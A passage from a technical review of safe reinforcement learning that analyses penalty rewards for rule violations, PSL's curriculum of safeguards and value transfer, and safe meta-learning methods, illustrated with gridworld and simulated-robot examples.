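Whether these examples contradict the theorem depends partly on how we read its main assumption, that a "safe policy" exists under which the agent can reach a desired state without a violation. In the proof, Omi and colleagues take this to be the policy with the highest probability of staying safe, if that probability is above zero. The gamble has a 90% chance of staying safe, so on this reading it counts as a safe policy and the theorem fails.

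A stricter reading requires that some policy have no chance of violation. If the task reward is also the same at every step, the theorem is true, because the fully safe policy receives $r_M$ at every step, no policy can do better, and any chance of a violation lowers the expected return. The same argument works with a varying task reward if some fully safe policy earns the highest possible task return, since the penalty then only has to break ties.

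These conditions are narrow. An agent whose reward never varies has no task to learn. PSL's gridworld also doesn't meet the conditions on the stricter reading, because one move in twenty goes in a random direction, and a series of random moves can take any agent into lava before it reaches the workbench.

### Can any discounted reward do better?

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot always translate a specification into discounted rewards that guarantee the best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the specification. The proof uses a map with four states. For every reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities on this map under which a policy that is best for the reward is not best for the specification.

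They write out the proof for the specification "eventually reach the goal" and note that it is easy to adapt to safety. In the safety version, the agent chooses once between two doors, and the designer's reward has to work in both of these worlds:

- In world 1, the left door leads straight to a violation and the right door is safe forever. A reward that works must give the right door a higher return, by some margin ε.
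- In world 2, the left door leads to a violation almost always, but with a tiny probability the agent stays safe forever. Behind the right door the agent stays safe for a very long time, but it has a minute chance of a violation at every step, so a violation is certain in the end.

Discounting makes all reward beyond some distant step worth less than a fraction of ε. If the probabilities in world 2 are close enough to those in world 1, both returns barely change, and the right door still has the higher return. But the left door now has the higher chance of staying safe. Both worlds have the same map and labels, so the designer cannot tell which one to write the reward for. The proof holds for any number of states in the reward machine, and even for rewards that depend on the agent's entire history, so a more elaborate safeguard cannot avoid the problem.

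The theorem in the PSL paper concerns the probability of never violating the rule. One may reasonably object that most people would want the right door in world 2, since a million safe steps followed by a violation look better than an almost certain violation now. That objection supports using a different specification, such as one with a time limit.

Alur and colleagues also show that the *long-run average reward* solves the translation problem for safety. The agent receives 1 at every step until a violation and 0 from then on. Over an infinite run, the average is 1 if the agent never breaks the rule and 0 if it ever does, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe. The gamble would score 0.9 and the delay would score 0.

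### The price of getting the objective right

The long-run average ranks policies correctly, but it makes them harder to learn. Suppose an agent can either repeat one action forever or take another that almost always leads quickly to a violation. If the repeated action never fails, it is safe. If it fails once in a billion tries, a violation is certain in the long run, so the other action is better if it offers any chance of escape, however small. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated probabilities can therefore lead the agent to choose a policy that will almost certainly cause a violation over one that is always safe. Alur and colleagues call a specification *robust* if such small errors cause only small losses. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety specifications and long-run average rewards are not.

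This affects which guarantees a learning algorithm can have. A *PAC-MDP* guarantee ("probably approximately correct") limits how many times the algorithm outputs a policy noticeably worse than the best one. The limit holds with high probability and depends only on the size of the problem and on the accuracy and confidence the designer asks for. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm, efficient or not, has it for safety specifications.

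The proof again uses two worlds that look alike. In one, repeating an action is safe forever and the alternative leads to a violation. In the other, repeating that action eventually leads to a violation and the alternative is safe. The difference comes from events of probability δ. Suppose an algorithm were guaranteed to output at most N bad policies. If δ is small enough, the algorithm will most likely see the same data in both worlds while it produces its first 2N + 1 policies. No policy is good in both worlds, so the algorithm must output more than N bad policies in at least one of them. The argument relies on δ being unknown, and Alur and colleagues mention methods that get a guarantee by assuming some knowledge of how rare the rarest events can be.

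Much of the work on temporal logic instead raises the discount factor. In the example with the gamble and the delay, the gamble becomes the better policy once γ⁴⁰ exceeds 0.1, at γ of about 0.944. Alur and colleagues describe a general result that for any environment and any formula in linear temporal logic, there is a discounted reward whose best policies are also best for the formula, provided γ is high enough. How high depends on the transition probabilities. If the delay lasted 400 steps instead of 40, the threshold would rise to about 0.994. A designer who does not know the environment can only choose a value near 1 and hope it is high enough. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether some reduction to rewards works for every formula without knowledge of the environment.

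### When nothing is random, a formula gives the penalty

A penalty is much more likely to make the best policy safe if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has only one possible outcome. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this case, under mild conditions, some finite penalty makes every return-maximising policy both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. Every larger penalty also works. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.

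Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty has to be. Their example is a car heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state *irrecoverable*, and an action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. Their calculation depends on H, the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the violation it makes unavoidable. For the car, H is roughly the time it takes to brake to a halt.

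Suppose task rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the agent receives −C at every step after a violation. At best, an unsafe action brings $r_{\max}$ for H steps and −C forever after. At worst, a safe action brings $r_{\min}$ forever. With both returns multiplied by 1 − γ to clear the fractions, the unsafe action is always worse if

$$(1-\gamma^H)\, r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min}$$

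and solving for C gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

For the tempting item, with rewards from 0 to 10, γ = 0.9 and H = 1, the formula gives 1.11, the same threshold as before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed these values:

| Longest delay before the violation (H) | Penalty per step (C) |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 |
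| 500 steps | about 151 |
| 1,000 steps | about 23,000 |

A penalty of 0.11 per step looks tiny, but the agent receives it forever, so it adds up to about 11. For short delays, then, a modest penalty is enough. For long ones the requirement grows exponentially, because the penalty has to make up for the discount. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the state that the unsafe action leads to, which makes their printed bound one step too short. A designer who counts in the same way should add one to H.)

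To use the formula, an agent also has to recognise which actions are unsafe, preferably without crashing to find out. Thomas and colleagues have the agent learn a model of its environment, using a group of neural networks that predict the next state. The agent simulates ten steps ahead from states it has already visited, and learns from these simulated runs as well as from real ones. The program recomputes C as the agent discovers the range of the task rewards. The designer supplies only a test for whether a state is a violation.

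They tried this on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Falling over counted as a violation for all but the cheetah, which violated the rule if its head touched the ground. Four other methods that learned without a model of the environment reached similar or lower returns and had several times as many violations. Part of the new method's advantage may come from its model and not from the penalty. Comparing it with the same algorithm with C set to 0 is a fairer test of the penalty. That version learned about as quickly but had more violations.

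Thomas and colleagues also proved that the method picks safe actions in some states even when the model is imperfect. This holds only if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which averaged over the predictions because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

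### Chance breaks the formula

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline how the bound might extend to environments where outcomes depend on chance. An action now counts as safe if the probability of a violation is below some level p, provided the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. After any other action, the probability of a violation within H steps is at least q. The resulting formula for C has $q\gamma^H - p$ in the denominator. But they note that q can be at most p, which makes the denominator negative, and dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies the condition they started from.

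The reason is the same as for the gamble and the delay. In the worst case, the safer action's small risk comes immediately, while the riskier action's violation comes only after H steps. A bound that depends only on p, q and H cannot exclude this case. A penalty may still work in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know more about that environment to find it.

According to Massiani and colleagues, a penalty can enforce a risk limit of zero, at least in their deterministic setting, but it generally cannot reproduce the best policy under a limit above zero. On the lava floor, for example, the best policy under a limit of 0.05 falls per trip took the edge route on 31% of trips. No fixed penalty reliably leads an agent to that mixture. The edge route is better on every trip if the penalty for a fall is below about 5, and the detour is better if the penalty is higher. If the two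 routes tie exactly, the mixture is among the best policies, but the agent has no reason to prefer it to the others.

### Learning the penalty from experience

In *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for a penalty that works in random environments. In their setting, entering an unsafe state ends the episode, so the agent receives the penalty once. They define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that makes the best policies as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are. They bound it using two properties of the environment. The *diameter* is roughly the number of steps it can take to finish an episode, and the *controllability* is how much the agent's choice of policy can change the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

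A penalty that is certainly large enough is

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \times \text{diameter}}{\text{controllability}}$$

where the rewards are those of the task. The numerator is the most that an agent could gain on the task by being reckless for a whole episode. Dividing by the controllability makes the penalty large enough to outweigh that gain even if recklessness raises the risk only slightly. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a diameter of 20 and a controllability of 0.1, the result is 200. If being careful changes the risk by only one in a thousand, it is 20,000.

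In an early version of their theorem, the team claimed that this number was the exact threshold, so that any milder penalty would make the best policy unsafe for all task rewards. An agent one step from a safe goal worth 10 and one step from an unsafe state worth 0 is a counterexample. The formula gives a penalty of 10, but the agent will walk to the safe goal with no penalty at all. The 2024 version gives a lower and an upper bound instead, and adds a proof that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP.

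In practice, the agent estimates a penalty while it learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the method, in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. A state's value is the return the agent expects from there. The method works with any standard learning algorithm and leaves the designer with nothing to tune. The paper's abstract no longer mentions an exact bound.

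Under this rule, the agent calculates the penalty from value estimates that the penalty itself affects. If a robot is toppling and can only fall, the value of that state is minus the penalty. If the best state has a positive value, the difference between the two values is larger than the current penalty, so the next penalty will be larger. In environments with irrecoverable states, the penalty could keep growing throughout training unless something else limits it.

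The first experiments used a small grid with lava. The team compared agents trained with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 to an agent that learned its own penalty. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The team also varied how often the agent slipped. When it never slipped, it learned a small penalty and took the short route past the lava. As slips became more frequent, the penalty grew and the agent switched to the longer, safer route. It still failed more often than when slips were rarer, because it started right beside the lava.

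Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. They added the learned penalty to a standard algorithm called TRPO and compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods designed to keep a cost below a limit, which they set to zero. All three alternatives collected high returns but continued to hit hazards fairly often. With the learned penalty, failures dropped sharply and returns were somewhat lower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that earlier work usually allows a much higher cost, for example 25. The result shows that methods designed for a limit can go well over it when it is zero, but not how the learned penalty would compare at the limits those methods normally use.

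The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Its designers acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest giving milder harms a fraction of the full penalty.

### Why not use an enormous penalty?

If every penalty above some threshold works, the easiest choice is a very large one, such as a million. In theory this has no downside in the deterministic setting of Massiani and colleagues, but they warn that in practice an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and to an ill-conditioned problem, in which small numerical errors have large effects.

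The lava floor gives a simple example of poor exploration. Suppose a fall ends the episode and carries a penalty of 500. The detour is still worth taking, because its expected return is about 2.3, compared with 0 for staying at the start. But one fall wipes out the gains of about sixty successful trips, and an agent that always takes the detour has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling at least once in its first fifty. If it falls, its average return so far will almost certainly be negative. An agent that learns from that experience will then stay at the start and stop collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

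The numerical problem arises because a learner has to estimate all returns on the same scale. Without a penalty, the edge route and the detour differ by about half a point. If some states are worth −500, a neural network accurate to within 0.2% of that value can be wrong by a full point, which is enough to hide the difference between the two routes. Networks also generalise from one state to similar ones, so a very low value for a lava cell may lower the estimates for harmless cells nearby.

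Thomas and colleagues observed the trade-off when they fixed C by hand. With a larger C, their agents committed substantially fewer violations but took longer to collect high rewards. Omi and colleagues also found that a larger penalty reduced violations during training in the video game Doom. This result does not follow from Theorem 15, which covers only the best policy and not how an agent behaves before it finds that policy.

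Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice in practice, although it is often impossible to calculate. One workaround is to start with a small penalty and raise it step by step, as algorithms for cost limits do, but this allows more violations early on.

On a slippery floor, a very large penalty also changes which policy is best. The detour always carries some risk, so once the penalty for a fall exceeds about 1,000, the best policy on the lava floor is to stay in the left-hand column forever and never reach the goal. As Theorem 15 guarantees, this policy maximises the probability of never violating the rule.

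## How does PSL carry safety from one task to the next?

A penalty teaches an agent to avoid lava only after the agent has fallen in. PSL doesn't remove that lesson, but it tries to spare the agent from repeating it each time the rule changes. In the Minecraft-like gridworld, Omi and colleagues use a progression of five safeguards, all for the same map:

- One basic safeguard forbids creepers.
- Another basic safeguard forbids lava.
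- Safeguard 1 forbids both and also registers whether the agent has picked up wood, although wood changes nothing yet.
- Safeguard 2 permits lava once the agent has taken wood to a workbench.
- Safeguard 3 also permits creepers, once the agent has collected wood and iron and gone to a smithing table.

Safeguard 1 gives the machine a separate state for carrying wood, which Safeguard 2 requires. Although Safeguard 1 permits nothing new, it lets the agent gain experience with that state while the rule is still simple.

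The designers choose this order by hand. Omi and colleagues argue that randomly constructed tasks are often too hard or too easy to help, and that each new task should be at the edge of what the agent can already do. They consider the agent able to keep a rule once its expected return from the starting state has converged. They then move to the next safeguard.

### A task is a state of a safeguard

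Omi and colleagues use "task" in two ways. In their summary, a task is a whole safety specification. In the definition behind the algorithm, each task corresponds to a single state of a safeguard, together with a starting point, the transition probabilities of the combined process, an episode length and a loss to minimise. By that definition, the lava machine with the states Start, Carrying, Bridge and Violated contains four tasks, and an agent that picks up wood switches tasks mid-episode. A designer can therefore create a new task by adding a state to the machine, without building a new world.

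PSL keeps separate parameters and a separate memory of past experience for each safeguard state, so what the agent learns in Start does not automatically transfer to Carrying. On the small lava floor, four pairs of cell and move lead into lava. Lava is forbidden in both Start and Carrying, so an agent that learns each pair separately has eight to learn. Without some form of transfer, the safeguard's states would multiply the number of falls.

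### The algorithm

Training under one safeguard starts with a set of parameters $\theta_q$ for each safeguard state $q$, either fresh or imported from earlier training. At every time step, the program then does the following:

1. It reads the labels of the agent's current state and updates the safeguard's state to match.
2. If the agent has never been in this safeguard state before, the program moves the state's parameters a fraction Γ of the way towards those of its parent, the state that leads to it in the machine: $$\theta_q \leftarrow \theta_q + \Gamma\,(\theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_q)$$
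3. The agent picks an action, usually one with a high estimated return, and receives a reward from the safeguard.
4. The program stores the step in the memory for $q$.
5. It draws a random batch from that memory and adjusts $\theta_q$ by one gradient step, a small change in the direction that reduces the loss.

With Γ = 1, the new state starts with an exact copy of its parent's parameters, and with Γ = 0.5 it starts halfway between that copy and its own initial values. The halfway point is hard to interpret for a neural network, because averaging the weights of a trained and an untrained network does not generally average their outputs.

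The transfer happens only once, so its timing matters. If an agent happens to find wood on its third move, the Carrying state inherits its parameters from the Start state when Start has had almost no training, and later training in Start doesn't update Carrying. Training under the simpler safeguards first avoids this, provided their parameters are transferred to the next machine.

However, a state's parent belongs to the same machine, so step 2 cannot carry anything from one safeguard to the next. The only link between safeguards is the instruction to "import (or initialize)" the parameters at the beginning. Omi and colleagues don't specify which old state should supply the parameters for which new one. The old Start state is the obvious source for the new one, but the two basic safeguards each have their own, and Safeguard 1 has only one to fill. If the agent instead learns the two basic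 rules in turn with the same parameters, touching a creeper isn't penalized while it is learning about lava, so it may unlearn some of its caution about creepers.

### What a new state inherits

For small worlds, PSL stores a table of *action values*. The action value Q(⟨s, q⟩, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in cell s while the safeguard is in state q. When the agent reaches a pair ⟨s, q⟩ for the first time, the program fills in its values from the same cell under up to k earlier safeguard states:

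$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{Q_1 + \Gamma Q_2 + \Gamma^2 Q_3 + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1} Q_k}{k}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the action's value under the parent, $Q_2$ is its value under the grandparent, and so on. Suppose k = 2 and Γ = 0.5, and that stepping down into the lava has a value of −8 in the parent and −4 in the grandparent. The new value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-8 + 0.5 \times (-4)\big) = -5$$

Now suppose both ancestors have the value −8. The new state should presumably start at −8 too, but the formula gives ½(−8 − 4) = −6. The weights are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, while the formula divides by 2. Dividing by 1.5 would give −8. The loss grows with the number of ancestors, as the starting values show when every ancestor has the value −8:

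| Number of ancestors (k) | Γ = 0.5 | Γ = 0.9 | Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | −6.0 | −7.6 | −8.0 |
| 3 | −4.7 | −7.2 | −8.0 |
| 5 | −3.1 | −6.6 | −8.0 |

The loss can also build up along a chain of states. With k = 2 and Γ = 0.5, a state whose ancestors are both at −8 starts at −6, its child at −5 and its grandchild at −4. Only stepping into the lava would correct these numbers, which a well-behaved agent doesn't do.

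If all the values in a cell shrink by the same factor, their order stays the same, so an agent that always takes the best-rated action behaves as before. But a learning agent also explores, and for this Omi and colleagues suggest Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$ and the "temperature" τ controls how often the agent tries low-valued actions. With τ = 2 and a safe alternative worth 0, the agent steps into the lava 1.8% of the time if that step has a value of −8, and 4.7% of the time if the value shrinks to −6.

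The error probably arose from combining two earlier formulas that Omi and colleagues cite as inspiration. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) estimates the value of an unfamiliar state by averaging over the k most similar states in memory. All k count equally, so dividing by k is correct. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) gives more similar states more weight and divides by the sum of the weights. PSL has unequal weights but divides by k. Both earlier methods also look for states that resemble the current one, while PSL takes the same cell at an earlier stage of the rule.

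The tabular formula also uses Γ differently from step 2 of the algorithm. With a single ancestor, the formula passes on the ancestor's full value whatever Γ is, whereas step 2 with Γ = 0.5 would move a table entry from 0 only halfway, to −4. The two rules agree only when there is one ancestor and Γ = 1.

*MaxQInit*, a method described in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021), starts from an action's highest value in any past task rather than the average, so past values of −8 and −4 give a starting value of −4. This optimism helps the agent explore efficiently, since it will try anything that was ever worthwhile. It is a poor fit for safety, because one past task in which lava was harmless would override what the agent learned about lava in all the others. Starting from the lowest past value would be the cautious choice, and PSL's average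 lies between the two.

### Is this meta-learning?

Omi and colleagues call PSL a meta-learning framework and cite Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, for the goal of learning new tasks from little experience. That method, known as MAML, searches for initial parameters θ from which ordinary learning works well. For each task $i$ in a randomly drawn batch, the agent collects some episodes and takes a trial gradient step:

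$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that task and α is the step size. It then collects new episodes with the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$, and the outer loop changes θ to reduce the total loss *after* adaptation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

So MAML may produce a θ that performs badly on every task, as long as one step from θ gives a good policy for each. For example, the tasks might be to predict sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero, so a network trained on all of them at once learns to predict zero everywhere. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) points out that a meta-learned network also predicts roughly zero at first, but its internal features let it fit a new wave from ten points.

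There is a reasonable case for calling PSL meta-learning. Its designers want an agent that adapts quickly to a safeguard it hasn't seen, and they describe Safeguard 3 as the new specification after training on the other four. Initial parameters are also part of a learning algorithm, and PSL sets them using earlier tasks. Its update even has the same form as the one in Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that Nichol and colleagues introduced:

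$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon\,(\tilde\phi - \phi)$$

Here φ is the shared starting point, $\tilde\phi$ is the result of training on one task from that point, and ε is a fraction like Γ.

But Reptile repeats this update over many randomly drawn tasks, so φ gradually settles at a point from which all of them are easy to learn. PSL applies its update once per safeguard state and moves the new task's parameters towards those of an old one, so it doesn't build up a shared starting point. Reptile's effect also depends on the number of gradient steps per task. Nichol and colleagues show that with one step, Reptile is just ordinary training on the average loss. With several steps, the update also favours parameters for which learning from one batch of a task's data helps on another batch.

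The stronger objection is that PSL has only the inner of meta-learning's two nested loops. Its gradient steps reduce the loss on the current task, but PSL never measures how fast the agent adapts to the next safeguard or updates anything to speed that up. Algorithm 1 labels the result of its gradient step "adapted parameters", as MAML does, but it lacks MAML's outer update. Beck and colleagues draw the same distinction with the example of a robot chef. If the robot is trained in one kitchen and then fine-tuned in another, the first stage of training doesn't take the fine-tuning into account, whereas meta-learning trains the robot for it.

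A PSL agent observes the safeguard's state, which tells it which task it faces. Beck and colleagues call this setting multi-task learning and describe it as generally easier than meta-learning, where the agent has to work out the task from experience. PSL is better described as transfer learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, than as meta-learning.

The label affects what to expect. In Finn and colleagues' experiments, simulated cheetahs and four-legged ants had to run at a new speed or in a new direction. Policies that started from MAML's parameters did well after two or three gradient steps. Policies pretrained on the same tasks in the ordinary way adapted much more slowly, and in some cases did worse than policies that started from random weights, which shows that inherited parameters can hurt. Simple transfer may work better in PSL, because its safeguards conflict less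 than running forwards and running backwards do.

MAML alone would not make the agent safer, though, because its objective counts only what happens after the gradient step. In one test, the agent was a point on a plane that had to find a new goal, and it was trained to perform well after one update based on 20 attempts. If there were lava on that plane, the agent could fall in on all 20 attempts and the objective would not penalize it.

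### A teacher that learns the curriculum

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, present CISR, which also trains an agent in stages but lets a program, the teacher, choose them. They compare it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, with training wheels first and knee guards later. The teacher has a fixed set of *interventions*, each with a set of trigger states and a way of moving the agent from them to safety. If the trigger states surround every unsafe state, the teacher will always catch the agent before it reaches one. The teacher will be gone after training, so CISR limits rescues to keep the agent from relying on them.

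The teacher tries one sequence of interventions on a student, measures how well that student performs at the end, and tries an improved sequence on a new student. The sequence includes thresholds, based on the student's return and rate of rescues, for moving to the next stage. The student keeps its policy and value estimates between stages, much as PSL imports its parameters.

In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, one intervention sent the student back to the start, and students trained with it alone did not explore enough to reach the goal. Gentler interventions returned the student to its previous cell. Students trained with these found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real environment doesn't allow. After practising on 30 students, the teacher chose to begin with a gentle intervention and switch to the strict one.

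The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the student lands a spacecraft on rugged ground it cannot sense. The "narrow" intervention confines the craft to a small region above the landing pad, and the "wide" one allows more room. The results are averages over ten students:

| Training | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
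| Narrow only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Learned curriculum (narrow, then wide) | 1.6 | 88.4% |

Students taught with the learned curriculum were nearly as successful in the end as unprotected students, with about a thousandth as many failures. The table omits the failures of the teacher's earlier students, but at two or three each, even 30 such students would add fewer than a hundred. The same curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network.

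Turchetta and colleagues say that CISR can be viewed as meta-learning, and their claim is easier to defend than the same claim for PSL. CISR has an outer loop that changes the curriculum based on the students' final performance. PSL's designers fix the sequence in advance and compare it with training under the last safeguard alone, which doesn't show whether another order would work better. However, learning a curriculum requires the teacher to train many students. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) falls between these approaches. It adjusts a safety budget while the agent learns, using rule-of-thumb settings and no pretrained teacher.

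Another difference from CISR is that PSL changes the rule between stages. In CISR, the unsafe states stay the same and only the protection changes, so caution learned early is still correct later.

### When an inherited rule no longer applies

Once the agent has taken wood to the workbench, Safeguard 2 permits lava, but the new Bridge state inherits low values for stepping into lava. If Start and Carrying both have −8, Bridge starts at −6 with the settings used above. Suppose crossing the lava is now worth 4 and the agent has learned that the detour is worth 3. With a temperature of 2, it will try the lava on only about one visit in ninety. If each crossing moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 4, the agent needs 22 crossings before it prefers the lava to the detour, compared with 14 if it had started from 0.

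The faulty averaging helps here, because with the full −8 the agent would try the lava on only one visit in 245. But it is a crude way to relax a rule, because it weakens justified caution about creepers by the same factor. The machine's transition table shows that lava leads to Violated from Carrying but not from Bridge, while creepers remain forbidden in both. A better method could use this to reset only the values of moves that have led to lava.

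Inherited values that are too high cause less lasting trouble than values that are too low. In Start, the agent may learn that walking towards the wood is worth a lot. Carrying inherits that estimate, although the wood is now useless, so the agent may at first return to where it found the wood. The estimate falls when the agent gets nothing there. An agent tests high estimates by acting on them, but it avoids actions with low estimates and so may never correct them. In PSL's gridworld, the trained agents eventually learned to cross the lava after collecting the materials, so they explored enough in that case.

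### When the next task has a new hazard

Suppose a new safeguard forbids a pit that earlier ones ignored. If the pit lies on a convenient route, stepping into it may have a value of 2 in both ancestors. The new state then starts with a value of 1.5 for that step, while an untrained agent might start with 0, so the agent with more safety training is more likely to step in. It has to learn about the pit through violations, as it once did with lava. A neural network might generalise from lava to a pit that looks similar, but the table cannot, because it stores values for cells and not for kinds of hazard. For the same reason, moving the lava to other cells would make the inherited table wrong even if the rule stayed the same.

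One remedy is for the agent to inherit less when tasks differ more. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bases transfer on how much the best possible values can change between tasks. The agent starts from an old value plus an allowance for the difference between the tasks. With an old value of −8, an allowance of 1 would keep the agent cautious, and an allowance of 10 would leave it free to explore. For the pit, though, the allowance raises the starting value even further, so the agent would still need another source of warning.

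Omi and colleagues' two game sequences avoid the problem because neither introduces a new hazard after the basic stage. In the gridworld, the basic safeguards cover both lava and creepers, and everything added later (wood, iron, a workbench and a smithing table) serves to lift a prohibition. In Doom, the hazards are lava and an enemy, and the later additions are a shield and a weapon.

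## Can an agent stay safe while it adapts to a new task?

A PSL agent observes the safeguard's state, which always indicates which rule applies. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen usually lacks this information, so it has to learn from experience how the kitchen differs from the ones it trained in, and it may break a rule in the process.

Suppose two lava floors look identical. On the first, one move in twenty slips downwards, as before, and on the second no move slips. An agent taking the edge route falls in on one trip in seven on the first floor and never on the second. It can find out which floor it is on by walking along the rim, at the risk of falling in. It can also test the floor safely by pushing against the wall in the top left corner, where a slip does no harm. If it initially considers the two floors equally likely, 60 pushes without a slip lower the chance that the floor is slippery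 to about 4%. However, in the same time it could have reached the goal seven times by the detour.

### Early methods

Grbic and Risi's 2020 method gives the agent a second network, the "instinct", which evolves over many tasks and then stays fixed. In a new task, it dampens the learning network's random actions near hazards. This works because the hazards are the same in every task.

*MESA* (2021) does not make that assumption. Its method first learns to estimate the risk of a violation from data recorded in environments that respond differently to the same actions. It then adjusts the estimate with a small dataset from the new environment. While the agent learns there, a recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk is too high. In simulation, this cut violations by up to half. Someone still has to collect the small dataset in the new environment before the adjusted estimate is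 available to help prevent violations.

The next two methods treat safety as a cost with a limit. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024; first appeared at a conference in 2023) proved the first guarantees for this setting. The guarantees bound how far costs exceed the limit on average over all tasks, and the bound shrinks as the tasks become more alike. A single task can still exceed the limit by much more than the average. For example, an average excess of 0.1 falls per task could mean that ninety tasks have no excess and ten have one extra fall each.

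Meta-CPO (Cho and Sun, 2023) computes each policy update by solving a small constrained optimisation problem, and its outer loop learns through those solutions. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out that this guarantees the adapted policy stays within the safety limit but doesn't address the exploration that leads to that policy.

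### Starting from a policy that is safe on every task

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) aim to keep every policy safe during adaptation. Their outer loop searches for a *meta-policy*, a starting policy that respects the cost limits on all tasks in the family and maximizes reward after one adaptation step. On a new task, the agent starts from this policy and repeats the adaptation step.

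A formula gives the result of each step directly. In every state, the program multiplies the old probability of action $a$ by

$$\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much more return the action brings than the old policy does on average from that state, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the same comparison for cost. A larger η makes the policy change less. The number $u$ is a price on cost, which the program sets high enough for the new policy to meet the limit.

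Suppose a robot initially drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a task advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +0.5, while driving slowly has −1 and −0.5. With η fixed at 2 for simplicity, the updated robot drives fast 73% of the time if the weight on cost is 0, 62% if the weight is 1, and an unchanged 50% if the weight is 2.

Xu and Zhu prove that if the old policy meets the limit and the settings are right, the new policy also meets it and earns at least as much reward. Since the meta-policy is safe on every task, every policy in the chain is safe. But the formula uses the advantages for the new task, which the agent has only just met, so Ni and Kamgarpour describe the guarantee as assuming that the new task is known. In practice, the agent has to estimate the advantages from its own experience. It can collect that experience safely with the meta-policy, but an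 estimation error can still make the next policy exceed the limit.

The designer also has to choose between strict safety and a strong guarantee on reward. With a meta-policy strictly within the limits, Xu and Zhu can only compare the adapted policy with the best policy that keeps a certain distance below them. If the designer lets the meta-policy exceed the limits by that distance, the comparison is with the true best policy, but the adapted policy may then exceed a limit by as much as

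$$\frac{4\gamma\,\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R$$

where $A_c^{\max}$ bounds the cost advantages, α is a further constant and $R$ measures how much the tasks differ. With γ = 0.99, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ alone is about 39,600. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless the remaining factors multiply to less than about 0.0025. The tasks would have to be nearly identical.

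The tests covered three walking robots and three collision-avoidance tasks. According to the abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the method complied strictly with the limits, with up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. It is faster largely because the formula replaces a search. Other groups have had mixed results. The method stayed safe in Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld, but a group at MIT could not get it to perform satisfactorily within the amount of experience they allowed. The same was true of the methods of Khattar and colleagues and of Cho and Sun.

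Like PSL, *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) deals with tasks that arrive one after another. It treats choosing the starting parameters for the next task as a separate reinforcement-learning problem, in which the tasks are the states and the parameters are the actions.

### Mixing a safe policy with a promising one

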